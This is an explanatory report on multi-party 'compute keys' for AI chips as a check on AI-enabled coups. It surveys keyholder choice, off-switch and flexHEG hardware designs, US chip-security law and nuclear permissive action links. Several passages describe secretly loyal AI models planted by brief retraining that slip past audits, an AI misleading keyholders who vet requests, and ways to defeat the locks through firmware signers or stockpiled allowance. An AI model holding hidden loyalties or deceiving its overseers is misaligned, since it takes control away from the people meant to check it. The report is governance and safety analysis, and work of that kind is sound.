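# Matching AI compute keyholders to the power grab they are meant to stop

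## Compute keys, their possible holders and the people who might seize power

A compute key is a cryptographic signing power that a chip, data center or AI model requires before it will do some specified thing, such as start a large training run. Compute means the specialized chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. Some proposals would divide the signing power among several independent people or bodies, called keyholders, so that the largest AI computers work only when enough keyholders approve. One purpose is to prevent a small group from using AI to take over a country. No frontier data center is publicly known to work this way, so most claims about how to choose keyholders are inferred from untested designs and older institutions.

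Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company wants ten million copies of its best model to work for a month on a project that only three people know about. Each chip will run a job of that size only if it finds a license, which is a signed permission with an expiry date. This license needs three signatures. The company's head of security, who works for the chief executive, signs within the hour. The other two signatures must come from an official at a regulator and an officer of the firm that owns the data center, neither of whom the chief executive can dismiss. If either declines, the job won't run. But the form describes the job as "internal research, priority", and both have signed forty similar forms this year, so they may see no reason to decline.

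### The refusals that AI could remove

Overthrowing a government has usually required many people to cooperate. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that launching a coup is like running Amazon or invading a country in this respect, and that needing so many willing people limits how extreme the project can be. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce that keeps the economy going. It counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The paper's argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons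 design, hacking and strategy, and that can also control robots, which would give a leader workers and soldiers who don't need to be persuaded.

The replacements still need chips to run on. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) begins its technical case for monitoring developers through their hardware by noting that compute is necessary, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls it a key driver of AI progress. Training takes a large amount of compute once, but every copy of the model then needs its own share of chips for as long as it works, so the supply of chips limits the size of the AI workforce. Forethought roughly estimates that if AI systems by 2030 compute as efficiently as the human brain, one company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies, each working about five times a person's hours, equivalent to the labor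 of 5 to 50 billion people.

Extra compute can also make each worker better. According to James Tillman's November 2026 essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, models trained to reason for up to 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) used to gain little from reasoning for a million. Some recent models keep improving well past the lengths they were trained on, and Tillman expects the effect to go furthest in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where incremental progress is easy to recognize. If he is right, two parties with the same model but very different amounts of compute have different capabilities. The 2025 coup report already recommends extra rules for cases where people share a model but only a few control the compute needed to get the best out of it.

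A lock on compute might therefore restore some of the refusal that automation removes, but it would be a weaker check. An army has thousands of people who can each refuse without being appointed to do so, and they can see the crowd they are ordered to fire on. Keyholders are few, a plotter can learn their names beforehand, and they see only a request. Using a multi-party lock on chips to counter the coup threat goes beyond what Forethought proposes, although the appendix to its report does suggest that compute-intensive AI research could need sign-off from more people and closer review.

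The AI itself could also supply the missing refusal. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, quotes a passage from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. According to the passage, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This disposition seems worth having, but the people who control the training can change it, and they are among those who might seize power. A compute key held by someone else works however the model turns out.

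### Which of the three risk factors a key can touch

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors: exclusive access to powerful AI, AI openly loyal to an institution's leader, and AI with secret loyalties. A compute key affects some of these much more than others.

Compute keys help most against exclusive access, where a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning or persuading. Forethought expects access to narrow both between organizations and inside them. It expects rising costs to leave fewer organizations at the frontier, and one may pull ahead once AI does most AI research or a government merges the leading projects. Inside an organization, the most dangerous abilities will probably be restricted, but a chief executive or head of state could demand access. Fewer employees may also have access to the best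 models if AI replaces the human researchers who now need them for their work. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay from May 2026, argues that this risk has become much more concrete since Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own, and did not release it to everyone.

A key helps here because most of the frightening uses of AI need a lot of compute. Designing an arsenal in secret, or searching a whole army's networks for vulnerabilities, would probably mean running many copies of a model for a long time, and a job of that size would need the keyholders' approval. But a head of state who wants a few evenings of superhuman legal advice on emergency powers needs hardly any compute, and no workable threshold would catch that. Forethought also wants auditors, legislators and others to have the powerful systems, and keys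 can't achieve that because refusing a job leaves the capability as concentrated as before.

It is harder for compute keys to stop a power grab that uses AI systems openly loyal to a leader. The report's example is a popular president who announces AI systems across the executive branch, demands that they put presidential directives first, and overcomes challenges from the press and the courts. If keyholders have already approved the compute for these systems, every order the president later gives them is ordinary use under an existing license. The keyholders can then only refuse to renew the license. That could matter a good deal if licenses run for days, but much less if they run for years or if half the country's benefit payments now depend on the same machines.

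A compute key does little against a secretly loyal AI system once that system is in service. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, defines such a model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. In Forethought's worst case, a chief executive has obedient AI systems build a secretly loyal successor, which builds the next, until one of the descendants runs military hardware. The keyholders approve each generation in good faith because it passes its tests. They could insist on an audit before approving a large training run, but planting a loyalty does not necessarily take a large run. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted one by briefly retraining small open models. Their scripted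 black-box audits never found the loyalty when the auditor did not know which politician the model favored, and the most successful technique found it in at most 17% of attempts when the auditor did know.

In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 showed some of this pattern, apparently by accident. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that the model consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and that xAI called this behavior unintended.

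The factors reinforce one another, so a key has some indirect use. Forethought thinks that exclusive access to AI research capabilities would let a chief executive insert loyalties that nobody else can find. Delaying a huge secret research effort might therefore prevent a loyalty that no keyholder could detect later.

The report's military routes to a coup divide in a similar way. Two of them, hacking an automated army and secretly building a new one, plausibly start in a data center. The other two use machines the armed forces have already deployed, which either are designed to obey one commander or have secret loyalties. Robots in the field may carry their own chips, and a license check in a distant data center would not stop them. For these, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* applies the same idea to the military AI itself, calling for several independent authorizations before it takes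 extreme actions.

Hadshar's more recent account, in the 80,000 Hours interview, adds threats that are harder for any lock to stop. Armed takeover is now one of three dynamics. The second is wealth, which AI may concentrate in a few firms that can turn it directly into more labor. The third is the public's ability to make sense of events, which rapid change or deliberate confusion may weaken. In Hadshar's scenario, elections continue, but AI companies shape who stands in them and what voters believe. A keyholder would see a long series of commercial requests, none of which looks like part of a coup, and would be right to sign nearly all of them.

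### Who might try

Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a country's foreign enemies. Sorting these possible plotters by what they already control helps in choosing keyholders.

Of the people who might seize power, a rogue insider has the least power to begin with. This is an employee, perhaps an engineer with broad permissions, who abuses legitimate access. The US definition of insider risk, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), also covers unwitting harm by insiders. The paper argues that a misaligned AI model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, poses the same risk as a person would when it works inside a government agency.

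The firm's leaders can hire, fire and rewrite the rules that bind everyone below them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", partly because they control large data centers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Forethought therefore wants security that holds against the company's most senior people.

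In a self-coup, a head of government uses the police, prosecutors and emergency powers they already control to take more power than the law allows. The leader holds office lawfully at the start, so the early orders may look legal to the people who receive them.

The firm and the head of government might also act together, and then neither would check the other. The firm would provide the models and the staff who understand them, and the government would provide coercive power and official secrecy.

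Finally, an armed force can occupy the data center without going through any formal process. The force may be part of the country's own military or belong to a foreign state. A foreign state could also act covertly. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers a foreign state that subverts a widely used American model and gains leverage while the United States remains largely unaware.

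### Who could hold a key

The candidates come from the firm, its suppliers, its government and beyond.

- Officers of the AI company, such as a head of security or an independent board member. They are the likeliest to understand a request, and many of them owe their jobs to the person making it.
- Cloud and chip companies. The cloud company runs the building and the chip company can put the license check into the hardware, but the AI firm is a very large customer of both.
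- The host government, meaning the government of the country where the firm or its data center is located. It would probably act through a regulator, and Forethought suggests that the law could require approval before certain dangerous developments.
- Courts and legislatures of the same country. They have their own legal standing apart from the head of government, and Forethought wants both to oversee any centralized national AI project.
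- Allied states. Forethought's precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use the atomic bomb against others without the other's consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would also spread data centers and key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would give allies something physical to withhold.
- International bodies. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores how control of compute could support an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites.
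- Citizens, perhaps a panel drawn by lot whose members each hold a share of one key. No official picks them, and somebody would have to explain the requests to them.

Company leaders and the host government could hold keys, but they are also among those who might seize power, which causes most of the difficulty. No candidate keyholder is a safe choice against every possible plotter. For example, a regulator is a sensible check on a chief executive but may be worthless against the president who appoints the regulator.

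The danger from keyholders also depends on what their keys let them do. In discussing how AI should interpret the law, Forethought warns that if widely deployed superhuman systems deferred fully to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. A compute key that only lets its holders withhold approval is less dangerous, because they can stop the machines but not direct them. They can still abuse this power, for instance by demanding something in return for ending a stoppage.

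### Reach, knowledge and willingness

A key protects against a given plotter only if its holder is outside that plotter's reach, learns in time what the approval is for, and is willing to refuse. These tests are a way to compare holders, and nobody has measured how real keyholders would do on them.

Reach covers every way of getting a signature without persuading anyone. The plotter might replace the holder with a friend, arrest the holder, steal the key or repeal the rule that requires it. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. It still considers them worthwhile, partly because many people would seize power only if it were easy, and a safeguard that takes a visible fight to remove makes that harder.

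Keyholders can also fail because they don't understand what they are approving, which is harder to notice. In the invented case at the start, neither outside signer was under pressure, but neither knew what "internal research" meant. Test results may not help them much. Tillman, in Forethought's *ForeWord*, argues that when a model keeps improving with compute far beyond its training budget, it becomes much harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. A keyholder who has read a reassuring evaluation may then be approving a job that uses a thousand times as much compute per task as the evaluators did. If keyholders use AI to vet the requests, an AI with secret loyalties could mislead them.

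A keyholder's willingness to refuse depends on the personal consequences. A cloud company officer who blocks the firm's largest customer on a suspicion may lose their job within a week if the suspicion is wrong. In a war scare, the same refusal can look like treason, and Forethought expects scrutiny to weaken during crises.

For a single holder whose refusal is enough to block the job, the three combine by multiplication:

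P(block) = P(out of reach) × P(knows in time, given out of reach) × P(refuses, given both)

With made-up values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the key works about 22% of the time. Making the holder completely independent raises that only to 24%, while doubling the chance that the holder understands the request raises it to 43%. People choosing a keyholder could easily make the mistake of putting independence first, because they can judge it from an organization chart but can't judge knowledge that way.

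Keyholders who know more about how the compute is being used also tend to be less independent of the people who might misuse it. The company's head of security may know precisely what the ten million AI copies are doing, but the chief executive can replace that person within hours. The chief executive has no power over a judge in an allied country, but the judge may have no way to tell whether the copies are working on a coup or a drug-discovery project.

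## How a chip or data center can be made to need several approvals

In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested requiring several parties to approve the riskiest AI jobs, giving them digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large uses of compute. Chips would start a job only after every party had signed it through a multisignature protocol, which requires signatures from several cryptographic keys. They called the idea speculative and thought only extreme scenarios might justify it, partly because everyone with a veto would gain great power over the technology. Engineers have since worked out much of how the chips would work, but plans for the keyholders remain vague.

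### One license from start to finish

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the most detailed off-switch design. The chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each of which handles a simple operation the chip needs, such as sending data left or right. Each block also keeps a counter, called the usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a freshly started chip can't compute anything useful.

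To get a license, each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer signs the nonce with a private key and sends back the result as the license. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuit, and checks that the license matches the nonce it just issued. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance, and each operation uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong until a new license arrives.

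Without the nonce, an owner could reuse one old license forever. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 trillion nonces. The chance that a new nonce matches any of these is about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie's count of licenses is ten times too high, which makes no practical difference.) Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the chip.

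This design has a single authorizer. Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties to protect against theft of the signing key, but leaves multi-party approval of chip use to future work. One way to add it would be for the chip to store several public keys and count valid signatures. Another would be a threshold signature, where each keyholder has a share of one private key and they produce a single signature together. The second method would require no changes to the chip, because the chip would receive an ordinary signature, but that signature wouldn't show who had signed. Enough keyholders acting together could also pass new shares to somebody else, and inspecting the chip wouldn't reveal the change.

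A license like this switches on the whole chip, whatever job it runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design called flexHEG, which would put a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. It would sit between the chip and the outside world and could inspect what goes in and out, so keyholders could license one training run and refuse another. But the guarantee processor is a single target for attackers, whereas the off-switch design has thousands of targets.

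### Five settings that decide what a lock can stop

Keyholders can block an action only if the hardware requires their approval for it. If only training requires approval, a chief executive needs permission to build a stronger model but can run ten million copies of an existing one without permission. To let keyholders block that, running models must require approval too. So could exporting weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to stop a rogue engineer from copying the model onto chips that don't require approval. Changes to firmware, the control software built into the chip, also need approval, because new firmware can remove the other approval requirements.

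The approval rule sets how many holders a plotter has to win over. Petrie and colleagues mention licenses that any one of a set of governments could issue, and licenses that need approval from most or all of them. With three holders, a plotter needs only one to cooperate if any one can approve, but needs all three if approval must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity also makes approvals much more likely to stall. If each holder is independently unreachable one day in a hundred, a rule that needs all three stalls on about 3 days in a hundred, compared with about 3 days in ten thousand for a rule that needs any two.

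License length determines how long keyholders must wait for a refusal to take effect. A chip's owner controls which messages reach it, so keyholders can't reliably order it to stop and must instead decline to renew its license. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which leaves time to repair a broken network link. The flexHEG paper gives three months as an example of how often chips might have to install new firmware. A coup can be over in a weekend, but keyholders who learn of a plot at a random moment wait half a license on average, which is about six weeks with three-month licenses.

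If licenses are very short, keyholders won't read a form for every chip every day, so they would probably let software sign by default. Their real decision would then be whether to turn that software off.

Plotters might also stockpile permission. Petrie's allowance runs down with operations, not time, so an owner could leave chips switched on but idle while new licenses top up their counters, then use the stored allowance after the keyholders refuse new licenses. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recognize this danger in any lock that counts cycles and suggest requiring usage reports. Their alternative to the counter, a secure clock, seems a better defense against someone willing to file false reports.

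The next setting is what the chip does when approval doesn't arrive. Petrie's blocks fail closed, meaning they stop the chip. If they failed open and let it run, a plotter could beat the lock by cutting the line to the keyholders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one intermediate scheme from RAND, a US research organization, in which a chip with an expired license drops to 1% of its normal performance.

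Petrie and colleagues also propose a "baseline ruleset", a list of uses that nobody could revoke. It might include any job on a small cluster of chips, or a particular model that the authorities have signed as safe. This would protect ordinary users from the keyholders, but it would also help some plotters. Each copy in an AI workforce can run on a small group of chips, and the model may already be on the safe list. The president's loyal AI systems in Forethought's example could then keep working even if every keyholder refused approval.

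The last setting is the response to tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows inspectors afterwards that someone has opened it. A stronger one would wipe the chip's secret keys, and could also blow microscopic fuses so that the chip never works again. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard, by analogy with international nuclear inspections. That seems reasonable for a treaty, where other countries have time to respond, but much less so for a coup, because a plotter who needs the machines for two weeks may not care if inspectors discover the tampering after that.

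### Cloud software and encrypted weights as alternatives

A cloud company could require several approvals using ordinary software. Providers already suspend accounts and limit how many chips a customer can use, and Ansari rates such controls as deployable now. A provider could also set its scheduling software to require three outside signatures before starting any job above a certain size. But the provider's administrators could remove that rule, so the outside signers would depend on the administrators' honesty and willingness to defy whoever runs the company. If the AI firm owns the data center, that person is the firm's chief executive. The customer could also move to another provider.

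A lock in the chip would still work after someone else took over the data center, and the owner couldn't remove it by editing a configuration file. This is its main advantage over a lock in cloud software, and it matters most when the plotter controls the data center.

Encrypting the weights protects the model rather than the hardware. Under Petrie and colleagues' proposal, chips could encrypt a model before it leaves them, so that only specified other chips can decrypt it. If several keyholders had to release the decryption key together, a thief who copied the encrypted file couldn't use it without them. But the keyholders would lose most of their power once they released the key, because the chips would then have a working copy of the model, and without an expiring license nobody could take it back. Encryption also can't stop plotters from training a new model or using an unencrypted copy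 made earlier.

A company that wanted to start requiring several approvals soon would probably have to combine a rule in the cloud software with encrypted weights. That should be a decent obstacle to one rogue engineer, but a weak one to the executives who can order the engineers to remove it.

### The firmware signer is a hidden keyholder

If three independent officials must sign every license but the chip company alone signs firmware, a plotter with enough influence over the company needs none of the officials. The company signs an update that makes the chips treat every license as valid, the data center installs it, and the chips run. The officials may not learn for weeks that their keys no longer do anything.

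Manufacturers of consumer devices normally control updates with their own private key. Petrie and Aarne would instead require k of n parties to approve each update. The guarantee processor would compute a fingerprint of the proposed firmware, count at most one valid signature from each party on its list, and install the update once it had counted k. They add that an update could change the list of signers or the number needed for later updates. Whoever controls the firmware can therefore choose the future keyholders.

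In practice, therefore, a group can run the chips if it includes either enough license signers or enough firmware signers. Requiring three of five license signers gives little protection if one firmware signature can remove that requirement.

One remedy is to make firmware at least as hard to approve as a license, with signers at least as independent. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changes to the whole system might need a supermajority, while small adjustments within a fixed range might need fewer signatures. Stricter approval slows repairs as well as sabotage. If someone discovers a flaw that lets chips run without a license, the lock is useless until enough signers understand and approve the fix.

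License signers also gain some power over firmware, because a license can require a minimum firmware version. They could use this to force an unwilling owner to install a security fix. If plotters controlled both the license signers and the firmware signers, they could force a harmful update onto every chip in the same way.

Petrie's off-switch avoids much of this problem because the public key is part of the circuit, and no update can change it. But this also means nobody can cancel a stolen signing key on chips that already exist. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, which limits how many chips a thief could unlock with one stolen key. The chip's designers and manufacturers could still build in a way around the blocks, so Petrie recommends auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

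### Chips can count computation but can't judge its purpose

Checking a signature is routine for a chip, but counting computation across thousands of chips is harder. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to do it. Each chip keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data, and sends the log with its results. The receiving chip compares that log with its own and keeps the higher figure for each entry.

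In one example, a chip does 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the second would return a total of 3,000, and the first would add that to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Recording the operations as separate entries gives the correct total of 3,000.

A developer might try to get around a limit by stopping a training run and continuing from the saved model as if it were a new run. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose delaying data that enters from outside unless an auditor has vouched for it. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, they calculate that reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months. The method should work less well against a workforce of AI copies, because each copy can look like a small, unrelated job.

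A count can't show what the work is for. Petrie and colleagues point out that if chips are searching a computer system for weaknesses, the hardware can't detect whether the user means to repair or exploit them. They also say that it can't verify who really benefits from a job. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to prevent a power grab, because an AI system may do almost identical computations whether it is drafting emergency regulations for a cabinet or for a president planning to ignore the courts.

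Hardware could still give keyholders better information than a form does. In the invented case at the start of this report, a guarantee processor might have shown the regulator that the job used an unreleased model on unusually many chips, without the normal safeguards, and that might at least have prompted a phone call.

A person would have to answer the call, and a plotter would try to control that person. The flexHEG paper expects inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work to supply some of the missing context. Those sources help a keyholder only if they don't report through the people asking for approval. Companies also have fair reasons to limit what they disclose, since details of a training run can be valuable to competitors. How much each keyholder is told would therefore need to be negotiated along with the keys.

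### How much of this exists

Ansari assessed 20 hardware-related mechanisms in April 2026 and put multi-party control of training runs in the lowest category, speculative. Nobody had built a prototype of it. Ansari listed unresolved questions about how to manage the keys, what happens when a signer doesn't respond, who selects the signers, and how much delay they would add. Ansari also found conceptual proposals for several countries to share the power to disable chips remotely, but no detailed design.

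The underlying off-switch is somewhat further along. Ansari places it in the "requires R&D" category, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take about 4 more years to spread widely enough.

Petrie and Aarne similarly estimated that building the hardware into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, measured from when a manufacturer starts serious work to when older chips no longer matter at the frontier. If a manufacturer started now, that point would come between about mid-2030 and late 2034. They thought that adding parts to existing chips or changing their firmware might take 2 to 4 years if integration went smoothly, but would be less secure.

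A chip might also be slowed rather than stopped. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran typical language-model calculations. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. Shrinking a shared memory cache mainly slowed the stage in which a model reads its input, while adding delay to that cache mainly slowed the stage in which it writes its answer. An operator could therefore slow some AI work without shutting down everything else on the chip.

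A milder penalty might make keyholders more willing to use their power, since a mistaken refusal would do less damage. But an 80% cut only makes a job take five times as long, and a plotter with five times as many chips could make up the difference by running more copies. Ma and Forzani also leave open who should trigger the slowdown. They consider having an outside authority send a signed command, but acknowledge that an adversary may try to block it. A chip that slowed down whenever its license expired would not depend on that command.

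### Chip-security law and the argument over kill switches

US legislation is heading toward tracking chips abroad but does not require anyone to approve their use. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped overseas, mainly to catch smuggling to China. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach the act to the annual defense bill. The sponsors needed no further approval to add it, but Congress still had to pass the bill.

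The Senate version summarized in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* comes a little closer to flexHEG. It would order a study of tamper prevention and workload verification within a year, and the Commerce Secretary could then require extra features within another two years. But the requirements concern chips going to or changing hands in foreign countries, so they would do little about an American chief executive or president who misuses chips in the United States.

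Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do it. Foster says they never put this in writing. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced in late November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling.

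Kill switches are more contentious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even compulsory location checks would give attackers new ways into important systems. A kill switch would be a more valuable target. Petrie warns that someone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. That is sensible, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many countries would not accept another country having that leverage over them.

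Having several keyholders answers this objection only under some approval rules. If a license needs k of n signatures, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. Any one holder can therefore block a license under a three-of-three rule, while at least three must refuse under a three-of-five rule. The third flexHEG report discusses how to handle deadlock among the approvers.

Location tracking could also become an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues note that if a chip runs only after a trusted server confirms its location, the server's operator may be able to shut the chip down by not responding. The Chip Security Act would require only tracking. If a later rule disabled chips in unconfirmed locations, the server operator would become a keyholder, even if nobody had considered how that operator would behave during a coup.

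## Nuclear weapon locks and the four threats they were meant to stop

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held elsewhere. It is probably the closest precedent for a compute key. The United States ordered these locks in 1962 for weapons it had stationed with its European allies, after a White House adviser listed the kinds of people such a lock might have to stop.

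### American custody on paper

The first American warheads for NATO reached Europe in 1954. Under a plan the allies adopted in December 1957, allied forces would operate many of the aircraft and missiles, but the United States would keep the warheads until it released them in a war. According to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023), at least one American custodian stayed with the weapons at all times, while the host country provided security.

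Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases in late 1960 and found that some allies could have launched weapons by themselves, particularly the weapons on aircraft kept ready for immediate takeoff. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, described the problem to General Lyman Lemnitzer in a closed session (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He said there was a "fiction of possession," but that in some places the weapons had really changed hands. One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

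Holifield feared that someone would seize a weapon in "a Colonel's Revolt", and Turkey was the obvious place for one. The committee's staff warned that leaders of a Turkish army coup might take a poorly guarded weapon and threaten their rivals or the government with it, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US records. The staff said that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, had twice almost ordered the weapons out of the country during Turkey's 1960 coup. Norstad denied this and said that officers had only reviewed their routine evacuation plans.

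Harold Agnew, a consultant to the committee, had suggested an electronic device with a master control that Americans would hold. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a 1961 discussion of using such devices in Europe, along with other ways of "raising the threshold of command". The lock does this by raising the rank of the most junior person who can fire the weapon.

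### Wiesner's four objectives and five options

Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the available equipment in a memorandum of May 29, 1962. Kennedy attached it to his order adopting the locks, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated June 6. Wiesner listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Prevent one deranged individual from using a weapon.
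2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authorization during high tension or combat.
4. Make weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seizes them.

Wiesner thought existing precautions at least partly protected against a deranged individual, and that the new locks would add "probably decisive" protection. For troops who held the weapons in a crisis, he claimed only that the locks would deter unauthorized use. He did not review the legal question.

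Of the four threats, seizure was the only one that the available equipment could not fully stop. Wiesner judged that further development was needed to ensure that a weapon would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Seizure was probably harder to stop because captors have more time. A deranged officer has a few minutes before colleagues intervene, but an army that has captured a base can bring in engineers and work on the lock for weeks. Designers of AI chips that wipe their secret keys when someone opens the case are addressing the same problem.

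The White House memorandum also gives the Atomic Energy Commission's estimates for five ways of deploying the locks.

| Option | Weapons fitted with locks | Total cost | Completed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
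| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including those for the British systems | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | Option III, plus US forces' own NATO weapons, except those on US systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | Option IV, plus US weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose option V, which cost $13.2 million more than option III. More than half of the money was therefore for locks on weapons that American forces held themselves. The committee that had pushed for the locks objected to putting them on these weapons. Holifield saw no need to risk delay with weapons on American ships. Lemnitzer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that a hurried device could leave US forces "disarmed in effect", for example if an enemy destroyed the headquarters that held the codes.

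Some generals also took the order personally. Bellovin (2025) writes in *When your security is too secure* that senior officers distrusted Kennedy and thought he distrusted them, although his real concerns were unreliable host countries and bases that Soviet-bloc forces might overrun. The generals had some reason to feel distrusted, since Wiesner listed American forces alongside allied ones and Kennedy paid for the option that covered both.

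### What the lock does, and how it differs from the two-person rule

For most bombs and longer-range missiles, Wiesner's memorandum recommended an electromechanical lock that would keep the weapon unusable until it received a preset number. Bombs that couldn't easily take this lock would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. The program had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry close to the front.

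The design of modern locks is secret. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) inferred from published work on weapon safety that they probably interrupt the high-voltage path to the detonators, without which the weapon can't explode. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts, so even a short code can be hard to guess. If a weapon allowed ten attempts (an invented figure) at a six-digit code, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

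Installing a lock leaves open the question of who should hold the code. Wiesner wrote that officers at any level of command could hold it, including the American custodian standing next to the weapon. If the custodian held it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it had been without a lock, and almost as exposed to anyone who could threaten the custodian. The same hardware could stop a colonel's revolt or barely slow it, depending on where the code was.

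The two-person rule, a safeguard separate from the lock, requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone is near a nuclear weapon or its controls. On the Titan II missile, for example, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both at once (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). Writers sometimes describe this rule as part of the lock. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, for instance, says a PAL needs two codes at about the same time and calls this the two-man rule.

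The two-person rule and the PAL stop different people. The two-person rule requires a second person at the site, but both people normally obey the same commander, who can satisfy the rule by ordering both to act. A PAL would still stop a commander who doesn't have the code, which is kept away from the site, but one senior officer might hold all of it. If an AI company applied a two-person rule by requiring two of its engineers to sign each license, its chief executive could still order both to sign. Requiring a regulator's signature would be more like a PAL. Dividing one code among several people is a further step, and Gustavus Simmons of Sandia Labs, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, contributed much of the mathematics for it.

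People also get around the two-person rule. As Bellovin understands it in his 2025 account, launch officers commonly worked out a trick for themselves. One officer could turn both keys by tying a string to a spoon, fastening the spoon to one key, and pulling the string while turning the other key by hand.

### Slow deployment and the all-zero code

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the locks one of the government's most urgent programs. But according to Bellovin's 2004 history, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, ten years after Wiesner's estimated completion date. In 1981, half of the locks were still mechanical combination locks. Missile submarines, which Kennedy's order did not cover, took longest. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), the Defense Department did not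 finish putting coded controls on all the submarines' missiles until 1997.

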